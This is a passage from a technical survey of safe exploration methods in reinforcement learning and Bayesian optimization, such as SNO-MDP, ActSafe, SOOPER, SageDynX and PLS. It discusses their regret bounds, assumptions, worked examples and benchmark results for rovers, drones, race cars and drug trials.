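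In the experiments, the first phase ended when the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest. The theoretical formula for the phase's length would have required more than 70,000 rounds at the experiments' settings of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$.

### A minimum price for a small margin

The dependence on $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from noise in the safety readings, not from a weakness in the proof. Losalka and Scarlett (2024) note in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* that a learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ noisy readings to tell a safety value of $h+\varepsilon$ from one of $h-\varepsilon$.

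This leads to a lower bound on regret even in a simple linear bandit. Let the safety of option $x$ be $-\theta x$, with $\theta$ unknown, and let the threshold be $-1$. The learner can choose $x = 0.5$, which it knows to be safe, or $x = 1$, which has a higher reward. The second option is safe by a margin of $\varepsilon$ if $\theta = 1-\varepsilon$, and unsafe by the same amount if $\theta = 1+\varepsilon$. Until the learner tries $x = 1$, it has only readings at $x = 0.5$, whose mean differs by $\varepsilon$ between the two cases.

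A safe learner may try $x = 1$ with probability at most $\delta$ in the unsafe case. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, comparing the two distributions of readings shows that the learner can't have an even chance of trying it in the safe case before round

$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{4\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 166 rounds. In each of these rounds, the learner loses the difference in reward between the two options. No algorithm can avoid this loss if it has to be safe in both cases.

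SGP-UCB's formula gives a first phase of about 208,000 rounds when the same problem runs for a million rounds in total. The formula depends on the margin in the right way, but its constants are too large to use for planning an experiment.

### Safe ground on the far side of a gap

Some losses are much larger than $1/\varepsilon^2$. Suppose an unsafe gap separates the seed from another group of options, which give 1 more reward per round than anything on the seed's side. Those options are safe in one world and unsafe in another, and everything on the seed's side is the same in both.

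Until the learner tries an option beyond the gap, its readings have the same distribution in both worlds. If its probability of trying one is at most 5 per cent in the unsafe world, that probability is also at most 5 per cent in the safe world. Its expected regret against the global safe optimum is therefore at least 950 over 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a safe learner cannot avoid this loss even with unlimited data.

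Two such worlds exist with Matérn kernels. Losalka and Scarlett describe a function that is zero throughout the seed and has separate upward and downward bumps outside it, which no reading in the seed can detect. With a squared exponential kernel on a continuous domain, a function that is exactly zero on a whole stretch must be zero everywhere. But a nonzero function can be so close to zero on such a stretch that noise hides the difference for any realistic number of readings.

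With a linear safety function the problem disappears, because accurate readings at a few well-chosen options determine the function everywhere. This lets SGP-UCB aim for the best option in the whole set and not only in the reachable part, but it requires a stronger assumption about the seed. For a linear constraint in $d$ dimensions, $d$ independent seed options are enough. For a squared exponential kernel, the analysis by Amani and colleagues requires on the order of $(d + \ln(T/\varepsilon))^d$ seed options.

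A rover also can't jump over the gap. Even if it knew the whole map, it could not cross ground that is unsafe everywhere, so it makes sense to leave the far side out of the benchmark. But SNO-MDP's benchmark also leaves out safe cells that the rover could reach but the Lipschitz rule can never certify, such as cell 3 in the earlier corridor, which was next to certified ground. If cell 3 had ten times the reward of any other cell, an agent that never entered it could still count as near-optimal. The theorems therefore measure the loss from not knowing the functions within the certifiable region, but not the loss from being confined to that region.

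### A variable that controls the risk

Gaps also stop being a problem if lowering one variable makes every option safer. In a drug trial, toxicity usually rises with the dose, and a dose of zero is safe for every patient. Losalka and Scarlett first studied this case for a single function that measures both payoff and danger. For each patient type, the safe doses form one interval starting at zero. If the function is also continuous, a learner can reach every safe dose by increasing the dose gradually.

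Monotonicity also makes the bound on samples independent of the number of options. M-SafeUCB finds the safety boundary to within $\varepsilon$ after about $32\beta^2\Gamma/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With $\beta$ and $\Gamma$ both at 5, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, that is 400,000 rounds for any number of patient types. With the same figures, SafeMDP's condition gives 58 million readings for 400 cells, though part of the difference arises because the older bound is loose.

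Their 2024 paper covers the more common case where reward and safety are different functions, and only safety has to be monotone. Enlarging the safe set can mean trying many poor options. Without some structure in the safety function, the learner can't tell which part of the safe set's boundary to expand to reach the best option, so SafeOpt may have to explore the whole boundary.

The M-SafeOpt algorithm also assumes safety falls by at least $m$ per unit of dose and reward rises by at most $L_r$ per unit. At the highest certified dose, the lower safety bound is at the threshold. If the safety interval there has width $w$, the highest safe dose is at most $w/m$ higher, and its reward is at most $L_r w/m$ higher. With $m = 0.5$, $L_r = 2$ and $w = 0.1$, the learner is at most 0.2 units below the highest safe dose and loses at most 0.4 in reward. The learner can therefore bound the reward it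 loses to uncertainty about safety, and it increases a dose only where doing so could beat the best reward it has already secured.

The resulting regret against the best safe option anywhere is of order

$$\left(1 + \frac{L_r}{m}\right)\left(\beta_T\sqrt{T\,\Gamma^g_T} + \alpha_T\sqrt{T\,\Gamma^r_T}\right),$$

where $\Gamma^g$ is the information gain for safety. This is the GP-UCB bound with one term for each function and a factor for the exchange rate between them. Losalka and Scarlett argue that some limit on both rates is necessary. If safety is almost flat just above the threshold, finding the dose where it becomes unsafe can take arbitrarily long. If reward can jump, a tiny error in the dose can cost a lot.

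In a simulated trial of two drugs, M-SafeOpt's average regret kept falling, while a version of SafeOpt continued to test poor doses near the boundary. On a pendulum task, the two performed about equally. The drug simulation had error-free readings, and Losalka and Scarlett calculated $m$ and $L_r$ from the true functions, which would be impossible in a real trial. For a rover, driving speed might serve as the safety variable, since a stationary rover can't slip on a slope it is about to climb. But the rover has no setting that reduces the steepness of a cell, so the result doesn't carry over to the Mars problem as Wachi and Sui pose it.

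### Limiting the total violation

A learner can avoid much of this cost if it may break the constraint occasionally. Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, have in mind problems such as configuring a cloud service, where a few slow responses are acceptable. They limit the total violation,

$$\max\left\{0,\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,h - g(s_t)\,\right]\right\}.$$

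In each round, their algorithm picks the option with the highest estimated reward minus a penalty weight times the estimated violation. The weight rises after rounds that seem to violate the constraint and falls after rounds that seem to satisfy it by a margin. The version based on upper confidence bounds is optimistic about both reward and safety, so it treats an uncertain option as safe, whereas SNO-MDP is pessimistic about safety and treats such an option as unsafe.

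With this rule, regret and total violation both grow at about the same rate as regret in an unconstrained problem. The learner needs no safe seed, only that some random mixture of options satisfies the constraint on average by some margin. Unsafe gaps don't stop the learner either, because it can try an option on the far side and accept the violation if that option is unsafe.

Zhou and Ji also show that the algorithm can keep the total violation bounded, or even at zero, by using a slightly stricter constraint. If the best mixture has slack $\rho$, tightening the constraint by $\varepsilon$ adds at most $2BT\varepsilon/\rho$ to the regret. Choosing $\varepsilon$ of about the same order as the average violation per round leaves the overall rate of regret unchanged.

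The total can be zero even when some rounds are unsafe, because nine rounds with a margin of 0.1 cancel one round with a shortfall of 0.9. This is reasonable for response times, but not for a rover, since later safe rounds can't undo a crash. The benchmark allows the same cancellation. If one option gives a reward of 1 and violates the constraint by 1, and another gives no reward and satisfies it by 1, the best mixture has an average reward of 0.5 per round and is unsafe half the time.

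*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) takes a middle position for an MDP with random transitions whose probabilities are known. Its algorithm, C-UCRL, limits the long-run average cost of every policy it runs, including those it runs while learning, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Like SNO-MDP, it uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, but it computes them separately for each state-action pair, without a kernel. In episode $k$ it follows a safe baseline policy for a fixed number of steps and then its own best policy for $k-1$ times as long.

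Its regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Over a million steps, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32 times larger than $\sqrt{T}$. The rate arises because the baseline runs for only about $\sqrt{T}$ of the first $T$ steps, so estimates that depend on it have errors of about $T^{-1/4}$, which add up to $T^{3/4}$ over all $T$ steps. The share of time spent on the baseline shrinks to about 2 per cent after 100 episodes.

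C-UCRL's baseline must also visit every state eventually. No such baseline exists if one state is a crater that would destroy the rover, so the method suits hazards that are tolerable in small amounts.

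## What changes when the effects of actions are also unknown?

In SNO-MDP, the effects of actions are known in advance, and "up" always moves the rover one cell up. But on loose sand the wheels may slip, and the same command may move the rover only half a cell, or sideways down a slope. For cars, drones and walking robots, the effects of actions are often the hardest thing to predict. Several recent methods therefore keep a belief about the dynamics, the function that gives the next state.

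### Error bars on the next state

The state is now a list of $p$ real numbers, such as position, heading and speed, and the actions are continuous too. The next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t,$$

where $f$ is unknown and $w_t$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent keeps one GP for each state variable, with the current state and action as input, and every step it takes gives a noisy reading of $f$. If $f$ has a bounded RKHS norm, the usual confidence bounds apply. After $n$ episodes, the agent treats a model $\tilde f$ as plausible if, for every state variable and at every state and action,

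$$|\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a).$$

These error bars cover a single step, but a plan has many. The second prediction starts from a slightly wrong state, the third from a worse one, and so on. Suppose each prediction is off by at most $e$, and one step can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$. After $k$ steps, the predicted and true states can differ by up to

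$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

With $e = 0.01$ and 20 steps, this is 0.09 if $L = 0.9$ and 1.87 if $L = 1.2$. So a small one-step error matters little in a system that tends to settle down but can make long predictions useless in an unstable one.

The error grows more slowly if the agent only needs to predict expected total cost and the noise is Gaussian. If two models predict next states a distance $e$ apart, and $e$ is much smaller than the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise makes their outcomes almost indistinguishable. The difference in expected future cost from each step is at most about $e/\sigma$ times the largest possible future cost, and these differences add up over the steps rather than multiplying. This is one reason methods with a budget on expected cost have better-looking guarantees here than methods with a limit at every step.

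Unknown dynamics also mean that the agent has to certify policies instead of individual cells. With known moves, it could mark a cell on the map as safe once and for all, but now the risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards and on how well it can predict the result. This fits Moldovan and Abbeel's argument that safety is a property of policies, not states.

### Exploring first, with policies in place of cells

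*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) extends the expand-first approach of StageOpt and SNO-MDP to unknown dynamics. The agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps, each starting from the same state. It knows the reward and cost functions, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget $\xi$. The safe seed is a set of policies that meet this budget.

Let $P_n(\pi)$ be the highest expected cost of policy $\pi$ under any plausible model. ActSafe certifies a new policy $\pi$ if some certified policy $\pi'$ satisfies

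$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le \xi,$$

where $D$ limits how much the cost can change when the agent switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule with policies as the options. The distance $D$ is very strict, however. Take episodes of 100 steps with costs of at most 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$. If two policies differ by only 0.001 in every action, $D$ is already about 100, the highest cost that an episode can have.

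The practical version drops $D$ and accepts any policy whose cost stays within the budget under every plausible model. As and colleagues describe these policies as a subset of the original safe set, but this need not be true, because a policy far from all the earlier ones may also meet this condition. The accepted policies are still safe if the error bars contain the true dynamics, since the true dynamics are then one of the plausible models.

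For a fixed number of episodes $n^*$, ActSafe ignores reward and runs the certified policy that could pass through the most uncertain states and actions. Then it looks for the certified policy with the best reward. The theorem guarantees that every episode meets the budget with high probability. If $n^*/(\Gamma_{n^*}\beta_{n^*}^4)$ is at least a constant times $(m+1)H^6/\varepsilon^2$, it also guarantees that the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one the agent could have certified in $m$ rounds of expansion.

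The sixth power of $H$ makes this number very large. For example, the theorem requires about 200 trillion episodes to get within 10 of the best possible reward when there is one state variable, 100 steps per episode, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, $\sigma = 0.1$, one round of expansion, and $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ are both held at 5.

In practice, the agent needed far fewer episodes. With GP models of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost, then used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. A variant that used only the mean prediction and an explorer with no safety constraint both incurred safety costs while exploring, but they ended with higher reward than the more cautious ActSafe.

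As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on simulated robots that navigate from camera images, with neural networks in place of GPs. It violated the constraint much less than earlier methods did but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three tasks where the agent gets a reward only for reaching its goal, it did much better than an agent that pursued only reward. These agents first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations did not count, so the tests show safe learning only after that period.

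### Keeping a cautious policy in reserve

An expand-first agent may earn almost no reward while it explores, and much of what it learns may be irrelevant to its task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), an algorithm with no separate exploration phase. SOOPER starts with a safe but mediocre prior policy $\hat\pi$, which an engineer might train in a simulator, or on recorded data, with a penalty for risk. The policy must meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, so it takes the place of the safe seed.

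The agent also learns a more ambitious policy $\pi_n$. Before each action that $\pi_n$ proposes, the agent estimates what would happen if it took that action and then followed the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The cost estimate is

$$Q_n(s,a) = c(s,a) + w_{\text{cost}}\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_n(s',a')\right],$$

where the mean model $\mu_n$ predicts the next state $s'$ and the prior policy chooses the next action $a'$. The second term is the uncertainty penalty, which the estimate adds again at every later step. Finding the worst plausible model would be intractable, but if the penalty is large enough, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the cost under that model. The agent can also learn $Q_n$ with standard methods, as if the penalty were part of the cost.

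Let $C_t$ be the discounted cost so far in the episode. The agent takes the proposed action if

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < \xi,$$

and otherwise hands control to the prior policy. The safety proof assumes that the prior policy then stays in control until the episode ends.

Suppose a car has a budget of 10 and has used up 4. Its learned policy would steer it between two obstacles. The model predicts a further cost of 3 if the car does this and then follows the prior policy, and the uncertainty penalty is 2 (both discounted to the start of the episode). The total is 9, so the car goes ahead. If the penalty were 4, the total would be 11 and the prior policy would take over. After more episodes, the penalty might fall to 1, and the same manoeuvre would be allowed. SOOPER expands the set of safe policies in this way, without the agent ever listing them.

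Handing over to the prior policy is safe because, when the car took its previous action, it checked that it could safely follow that policy from the next step onwards. SafeMDP's returnability test is similar.

The penalty that the proof requires is very large. If costs and prior variances are at most 1, its weight is

$$w_{\text{cost}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{p})\,\beta}{\sigma}.$$

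With a discount factor of 0.99, one state variable, $\beta = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 9,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 on a single step would add about 10 to the estimated cost and use up the car's whole budget.

### Simulated episodes that end early

The switching rule keeps the agent safe whatever $\pi_n$ proposes, so the agent can train $\pi_n$ without a constraint. It trains $\pi_n$ on episodes simulated with its learned model. Each episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the agent then gets a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's return from that point.

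Suppose this estimate is 15 at the point where the prior policy would take control of the car. If the car can find a way past the obstacles that passes every test and earns 25, training favours that route. If every alternative earns less than 15, the agent does better to let the prior policy take over. Earlier methods also ended simulated episodes when a backup policy took over, but they left the designer to choose the final reward.

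Methods for problems with a budget usually have to balance reward against a changing penalty for cost. Ending training episodes when the prior policy would step in avoids this and works with any standard reinforcement learning method, because the agent learns about safety from the early endings. When Wendl and colleagues removed them, the agent kept running into high costs and relying on the prior policy in two test tasks, because it could not learn from its training that the prior policy would step in.

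### One bonus for exploration and expansion

SOOPER trains $\pi_n$ to maximise the expected discounted total, under the mean model, of

$$\tilde r(s,a) + (w_{\text{explore}} + w_{\text{expand}})\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward with the early endings built in. The exploration part of the bonus makes up for the chance that the mean model underestimates a good policy's reward. The expansion part makes up for the chance that the switching rule interrupts a good policy that is in fact safe.

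A single bonus can serve both purposes because both problems come from uncertainty about the same dynamics. If the car drives through an unfamiliar bend, it learns how much reward it can earn there and reduces the penalty that made the bend look too risky. In SNO-MDP, by contrast, the beliefs about reward and safety are separate.

However, the weights in the proof make the combined objective behave much like an expand-first method. With the figures above, one action variable, Lipschitz constants of 1 and a spare budget of 1, $w_{\text{expand}}$ is above $10^{17}$. The total discounted reward is at most 100, so the agent would pursue almost nothing but information for a very long time. In practice the designer picks the weight. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, Wendl and colleagues found that a medium weight gave the lowest regret. With a small weight the agent failed to expand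 the safe region, and with a large weight it explored at the expense of too much reward.

### What the regret bound requires

Regret here is the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best policy that meets the budget. Wendl and colleagues show that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the budget in every episode and has regret of order

$$\Gamma_{N\ln N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}.$$

Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, this one covers the reward that the agent earns while it is still learning.

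The power of 7/2 on $\Gamma$ comes mostly from the bonus. The multiplier $\beta$ grows as $\sqrt{\Gamma}$, and the expansion weight grows as $\beta^3$. The bound on the loss in each episode contains the square of that weight, which grows as $\beta^6$, or $\Gamma^3$. The sum of the uncertainties over all episodes contributes a factor of $\sqrt{N\,\Gamma}$, much as in the analysis of GP-UCB.

For a Matérn kernel, the information gain grows as $N^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ now counts the state and action variables together. The regret bound is sublinear only if

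$$\frac{7}{2}\cdot\frac{d}{2\nu+d} < \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{that is, if } \nu > 3d.$$

SOOPER's bound requires the smoothness parameter $\nu$ to be above $3d$, where $d$ is the number of state and control variables. This is six times what GP-UCB's ordinary bound requires, $\nu > d/2$. A pendulum has three variables (angle, speed and motor torque), so $\nu$ must be above 9. For a car with four state variables and two controls, it must be above 18. The popular choices $\nu = 3/2$ and $\nu = 5/2$ are too small even for a single variable.

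With a squared exponential kernel, the bound is sublinear in every dimension. But even for the pendulum, with all constants set to 1, the bound falls below $N$ only after about $10^{42}$ episodes.

The constants are also much larger than 1. The proof has to relate the uncertainty on paths that the agent avoids to the uncertainty on paths that it takes, so it assumes that the prior policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, which gives every action some chance of being tried. For two controls that each range from $-1$ to 1, and action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the constant exceeds $10^{170}$. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it is still in the millions, and most engineers would find a policy with that much noise too erratic to use as a fallback.

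The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the best policy always stays under the budget by some margin, and the regret bound grows as this margin shrinks. Wendl and colleagues infer that the margin is positive because the best policy's average cost is below the budget. But the switching rule uses the actual cost so far, which varies by chance between episodes. Suppose the budget is 1, and the best policy hits an obstacle in one episode in ten, at a cost of 5. Its average cost is 0.5, which is within the budget. After a collision, though, the accumulated cost is at least 5, so the prior policy takes over for the rest of that episode, even if the agent's model is perfect. If the prior policy earns less reward, the agent loses reward in a tenth of all episodes, and its regret grows linearly. The theorem therefore needs the stronger condition that the best policy keeps a margin in every episode.

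A further assumption is that, from every state, the prior policy incurs no more cost than the best policy. If this fails, SOOPER can only approach the best policy among those from which the prior policy can safely take over.

The example also shows that SOOPER's safety constraint limits expected cost, so a policy that hits an obstacle on one run in ten can count as safe. SNO-MDP constrains particular states, which Wendl and colleagues list as an open problem for their approach.

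### Neural networks in place of Gaussian processes

An exact GP becomes slow with hundreds of thousands of readings, and a good kernel is hard to choose for a walking robot or a camera image. The practical version of SOOPER therefore uses an ensemble of neural networks that learn the same dynamics from different starting weights. The average of their predictions replaces $\mu_n$, and the spread replaces $\sigma_n$. This version also learns the reward and cost functions, which the main theorems treat as known.

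The spread of the ensemble's predictions is a reasonable signal of uncertainty, since networks tend to disagree where they have little data. But they can agree on a wrong answer, and no theorem gives a multiplier that makes the spread a valid error bar. The safety theorem holds for any model whose error bars contain the truth, but with an ensemble the designer can check this condition only by experiment.

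An ensemble can also estimate the uncertainty in long-run values directly, without a model of the dynamics. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) does this, but is optimistic about cost as well as reward, so it assigns low costs to unfamiliar actions. In its motivating example, an agent can reach its goal by a short path, where it rarely meets a guard but incurs a very high cost if it does, or by a longer path with a fixed, acceptable cost. A cautious learner overestimated the cost of the longer path and took neither, while the optimistic learner found the longer path. Optimism helps the agent find a good final policy but doesn't guarantee safety during learning.

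### The benchmarks and the race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a robot that must reach a goal among hazards. They trained each prior policy in a simulator with the wrong physics (a different pole length or motor strength, for example), then let the agent learn under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning in every task and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. It also worked from camera images on the cart task, and with a prior policy trained only on two million recorded steps. The reported costs are averages over 128 runs, which is appropriate for a budget on expected cost, but individual runs could still have exceeded it.

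In one test, the agent kept the switching rule but trained its policy with a standard method for constrained problems. It remained safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward. So the switching rule accounts for most of the safety, and ending episodes early accounts for much of the reward. In another test, the robot had to reach a goal half the usual size. An agent that started from the prior policy learned the task, but agents that started from scratch did not learn it within 200 episodes, even with the same safe fallback. The prior policy therefore also contributes a lot to how well SOOPER learns.

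The strongest evidence comes from a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car receives 60 commands a second, with delays in its controls and position measurements. The prior policy came from a physics simulator, and SOOPER then learned on the car. Over five runs with different random seeds, the reward roughly doubled and the measured cost met the constraint throughout. SOOPER also improved on a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

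In this task, the cost of touching a tyre is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so it is low for a gentle bump and high for a fast crash. This is sensible for a small car and some tyres, but the experiment doesn't show that SOOPER could keep a vehicle from ever touching an obstacle.

### Learning without resets

ActSafe and SOOPER both need someone to bring the robot back to the start after each episode, which is impossible for a rover on Mars. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with an algorithm called SageDynX. The algorithm also keeps the stricter kind of constraint, under which the state must, with high probability, stay within fixed limits at every step. The agent knows these limits, such as the positions of obstacles, but not the dynamics, whereas in SNO-MDP it knows the dynamics but not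 which states are safe.

SageDynX assumes a small safe region where a known controller can hold the system under every plausible model. For a drone, this might be a patch of open air where it can hover. Each plan must avoid all obstacles and end in the safe region, whichever plausible model is true. The drone follows the plan only until it has collected a useful measurement, then updates its model and plans again from where it is. It always has a certified way back to the safe region, but takes it only when it has finished learning or can find nothing more to learn from its current position.

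When the dynamics are unknown, deliberate exploration is hard because the agent may not reach the place it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues show that the attempt is useful either way. If the agent arrives close to its target, it gets the measurement it wanted. If it ends up far away, its model must have been wrong somewhere along the route, and the measurements taken on the way will help to correct it.

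To guarantee at least one reading with an uncertainty of $\varepsilon_c$ or more, the agent has to aim for a state with a higher uncertainty $\varepsilon_d$. Without noise, the formula is

$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c\left(1 + L_w\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k\right),$$

where $L_w$ limits how quickly the uncertainty changes from place to place and $H$ is the number of steps in the plan. With $\varepsilon_c = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $L_w = 0.1$, the target's uncertainty must be at least 0.07 for a plan of 20 steps and 1.17 for a plan of 50. This is the compounding of errors again, and the Gaussian noise argument doesn't help with a limit at every step. Noise makes the threshold higher still, so the agent can't learn the dynamics to an arbitrary accuracy.

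SageDynX also stops learning when further knowledge could add little reward. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward that its best certified plan is guaranteed to earn. When the gap is small enough, it returns to the safe region and uses that plan. The theorem guarantees that this happens in finite time and that the plan is close to optimal. This guarantee assumes bounded noise and fairly accurate knowledge of the dynamics inside the safe region, and it covers reward only over the planning horizon.

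In simulation, a drone had to follow a heart-shaped path and a car had to follow a track. SageDynX was compared with a two-stage method that resembles ActSafe but works without resets. The two-stage method explored first, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of its regret. Computing a new control plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop, fast enough for real-time use. The comparison supports learning only what the task requires, though the size of the gap in regret depends on how long the two-stage method explores.

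### Exploring two numbers instead of a whole policy

An agent can also explore safely without modelling the dynamics. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first train a policy on recorded data, so the agent takes no risks at that stage. The policy is a neural network with two extra inputs, a target for total reward and a target for total cost. These targets are meant to let a user request, for example, a cost of at most 20, but the actual totals often miss them, sometimes by a factor of two.

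The method, called PLS (Provably Lifetime Safe RL), corrects for this by trying different targets. It models the actual reward with one GP and the actual cost with another, both as functions of the two targets. It proceeds like StageOpt, starting from a pair of targets known to be safe. The GPs have only two inputs, however complicated the robot is, so the agent needs few trials and little computation.

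Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six methods that learn from recorded data, on nine simulated robot tasks. Only PLS kept its average cost within the budget on every task. The table shows results on four of the tasks for PLS and for the same kind of policy given the usual targets, the highest reward in the data and the cost budget itself. Rewards are scaled using the recorded data, and a cost above 1 exceeds the budget.

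| Task | Reward, usual targets | Cost, usual targets | Reward, PLS | Cost, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Ant-Run | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

On the first two tasks, PLS removed a violation with a small loss of reward. On Hopper-Velocity, the usual targets made the robot too cautious, and PLS used some of the spare budget to increase reward.

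The guarantee is for expected cost and depends on accurate GPs. Wachi and colleagues accept that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice. PLS finds near-optimal targets, which is weaker than finding a near-optimal policy. If the recorded data contain no example of a good manoeuvre, the policy may never produce it, whatever targets the agent tries.

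## What happens when the assumptions fail or the computation is too slow?

The guarantees for SNO-MDP and related algorithms depend on the norm bound $B$, the kernel and its length-scale, the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the noise scale $R$, all of which the designer must choose before the agent takes its first reading. An error in one direction makes the error bars too narrow, so the agent may certify unsafe states as safe, while an error in the other direction may keep the agent from ever leaving the seed set. The designer can't tune these choices by trial and error on the real system, because every trial has to be safe too.

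### Multipliers in theory and in practice

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4. To measure the effect, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, using the right kernel and a Lipschitz constant about 10 per cent above the true one. The theoretical versions compute the multiplier from a norm bound and the points visited so far, and aim for a failure probability of 1 per cent. Performance is the recommended option's margin above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible margin.

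| Setting | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Runs that never started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Theory, norm bound 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Theory, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Theory, norm bound 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

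With a norm bound of 2.5, the average violation rate was below the 1 per cent target. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on one function 13 per cent of runs were unsafe. With the correct bound there were no violations, but almost a third of the runs never began to explore.

Constants of 2 or 3 have worked on real robots, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that they can be useful. But they object that an engineer who finds the constant by trial and error may cause the accidents the algorithm should prevent, and that picking it out of habit makes the algorithm cautious without providing a guarantee.

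### A norm that nobody can look up

Fiedler and colleagues knew the correct bound in this experiment because they had built the functions themselves. They reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some formulas show what the norm penalises, such as rapid oscillation. Others allow a computer to approximate the norm from below, but safety requires an upper bound.

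The norm is also meaningful only relative to a kernel. In the corridor, the smallest norm that allows a drop from 1 to $-1$ between neighbouring cells is 2.3 with a length-scale of 1, 4.1 with 2, and 8.1 with 4.

Suppose the sensor is perfect, so the multiplier is $B$, and the agent reads 1.0 at cell 0. With $B = 1$, the lower bound at cell 1 is $0.88 - 0.47 = 0.41$, and the agent moves there. If the terrain is the one that drops to $-1$, this certificate is false. With $B = 2$, the lower bound is $-0.06$, so an agent relying on the interval alone stays where it is, even if the ground is uniform. More readings at cell 0 would not raise the bound, because the first reading was already exact.

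Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from the readings. The norm of the GP's posterior mean is easy to compute but tends to be too low. So at each step they generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings up to noise, and sort them by norm. They can discard roughly the 78 largest norms and use the next one as $B$. If the true norm comes from the same distribution as these 1,000, it is below $B$ with probability at least 90 per cent. This guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence, because the random sample could be unrepresentative. The estimated norm also replaces the Lipschitz constant, because every function in the RKHS satisfies a smoothness inequality that depends on its norm.

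In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for two of them. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices with $B = 1$ and did not find the best option in time with $B = 25$, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found the best option. The new algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum on a rotating arm for 30 trials without a violation.

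The weak point is the assumption that the true function comes from the same distribution as the designer's random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method Bayesian in effect. They built each random function from about 500 kernel bumps with coefficients between $-1$ and 1, which gives a typical norm of about 13 before the readings narrow it down. All the test functions had smaller norms, so the test was fairly easy, at least in the early steps. They respond that a fixed guess at $B$ also restricts which functions are possible, and does so without using any data.

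They also estimate separate norms on small cubes around past measurements, because a single norm for the whole domain can be needlessly large. For example, a controller may be stable at a setting of 0.9999 and unstable at 1.0001, and this abrupt change at the edge of the safe region can dominate the global norm. Local norms let the agent explore faster where the function is smooth. The risk is that a cube may contain an abrupt change that no measurement has yet revealed. Research on norm estimation continues, for example in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

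### A length-scale that is too long

Suppose the safety function in the corridor is a draw from a GP with a length-scale of 2, but the designer sets it to 4. After the noisy reading of 1.0 at cell 0, the agent estimates cell 1 at 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.26. It puts the chance that cell 1 is unsafe at about 1 in 7,000, when the real chance is about 1 in 30. With a multiplier of 2, it would enter cell 1, though it would have stayed at cell 0 if the length-scale were correct. If the designer sets the length-scale to 1 instead, the lower bound at cell 1 falls to about $-1$, and the agent is stuck unless it can certify the cell another way.

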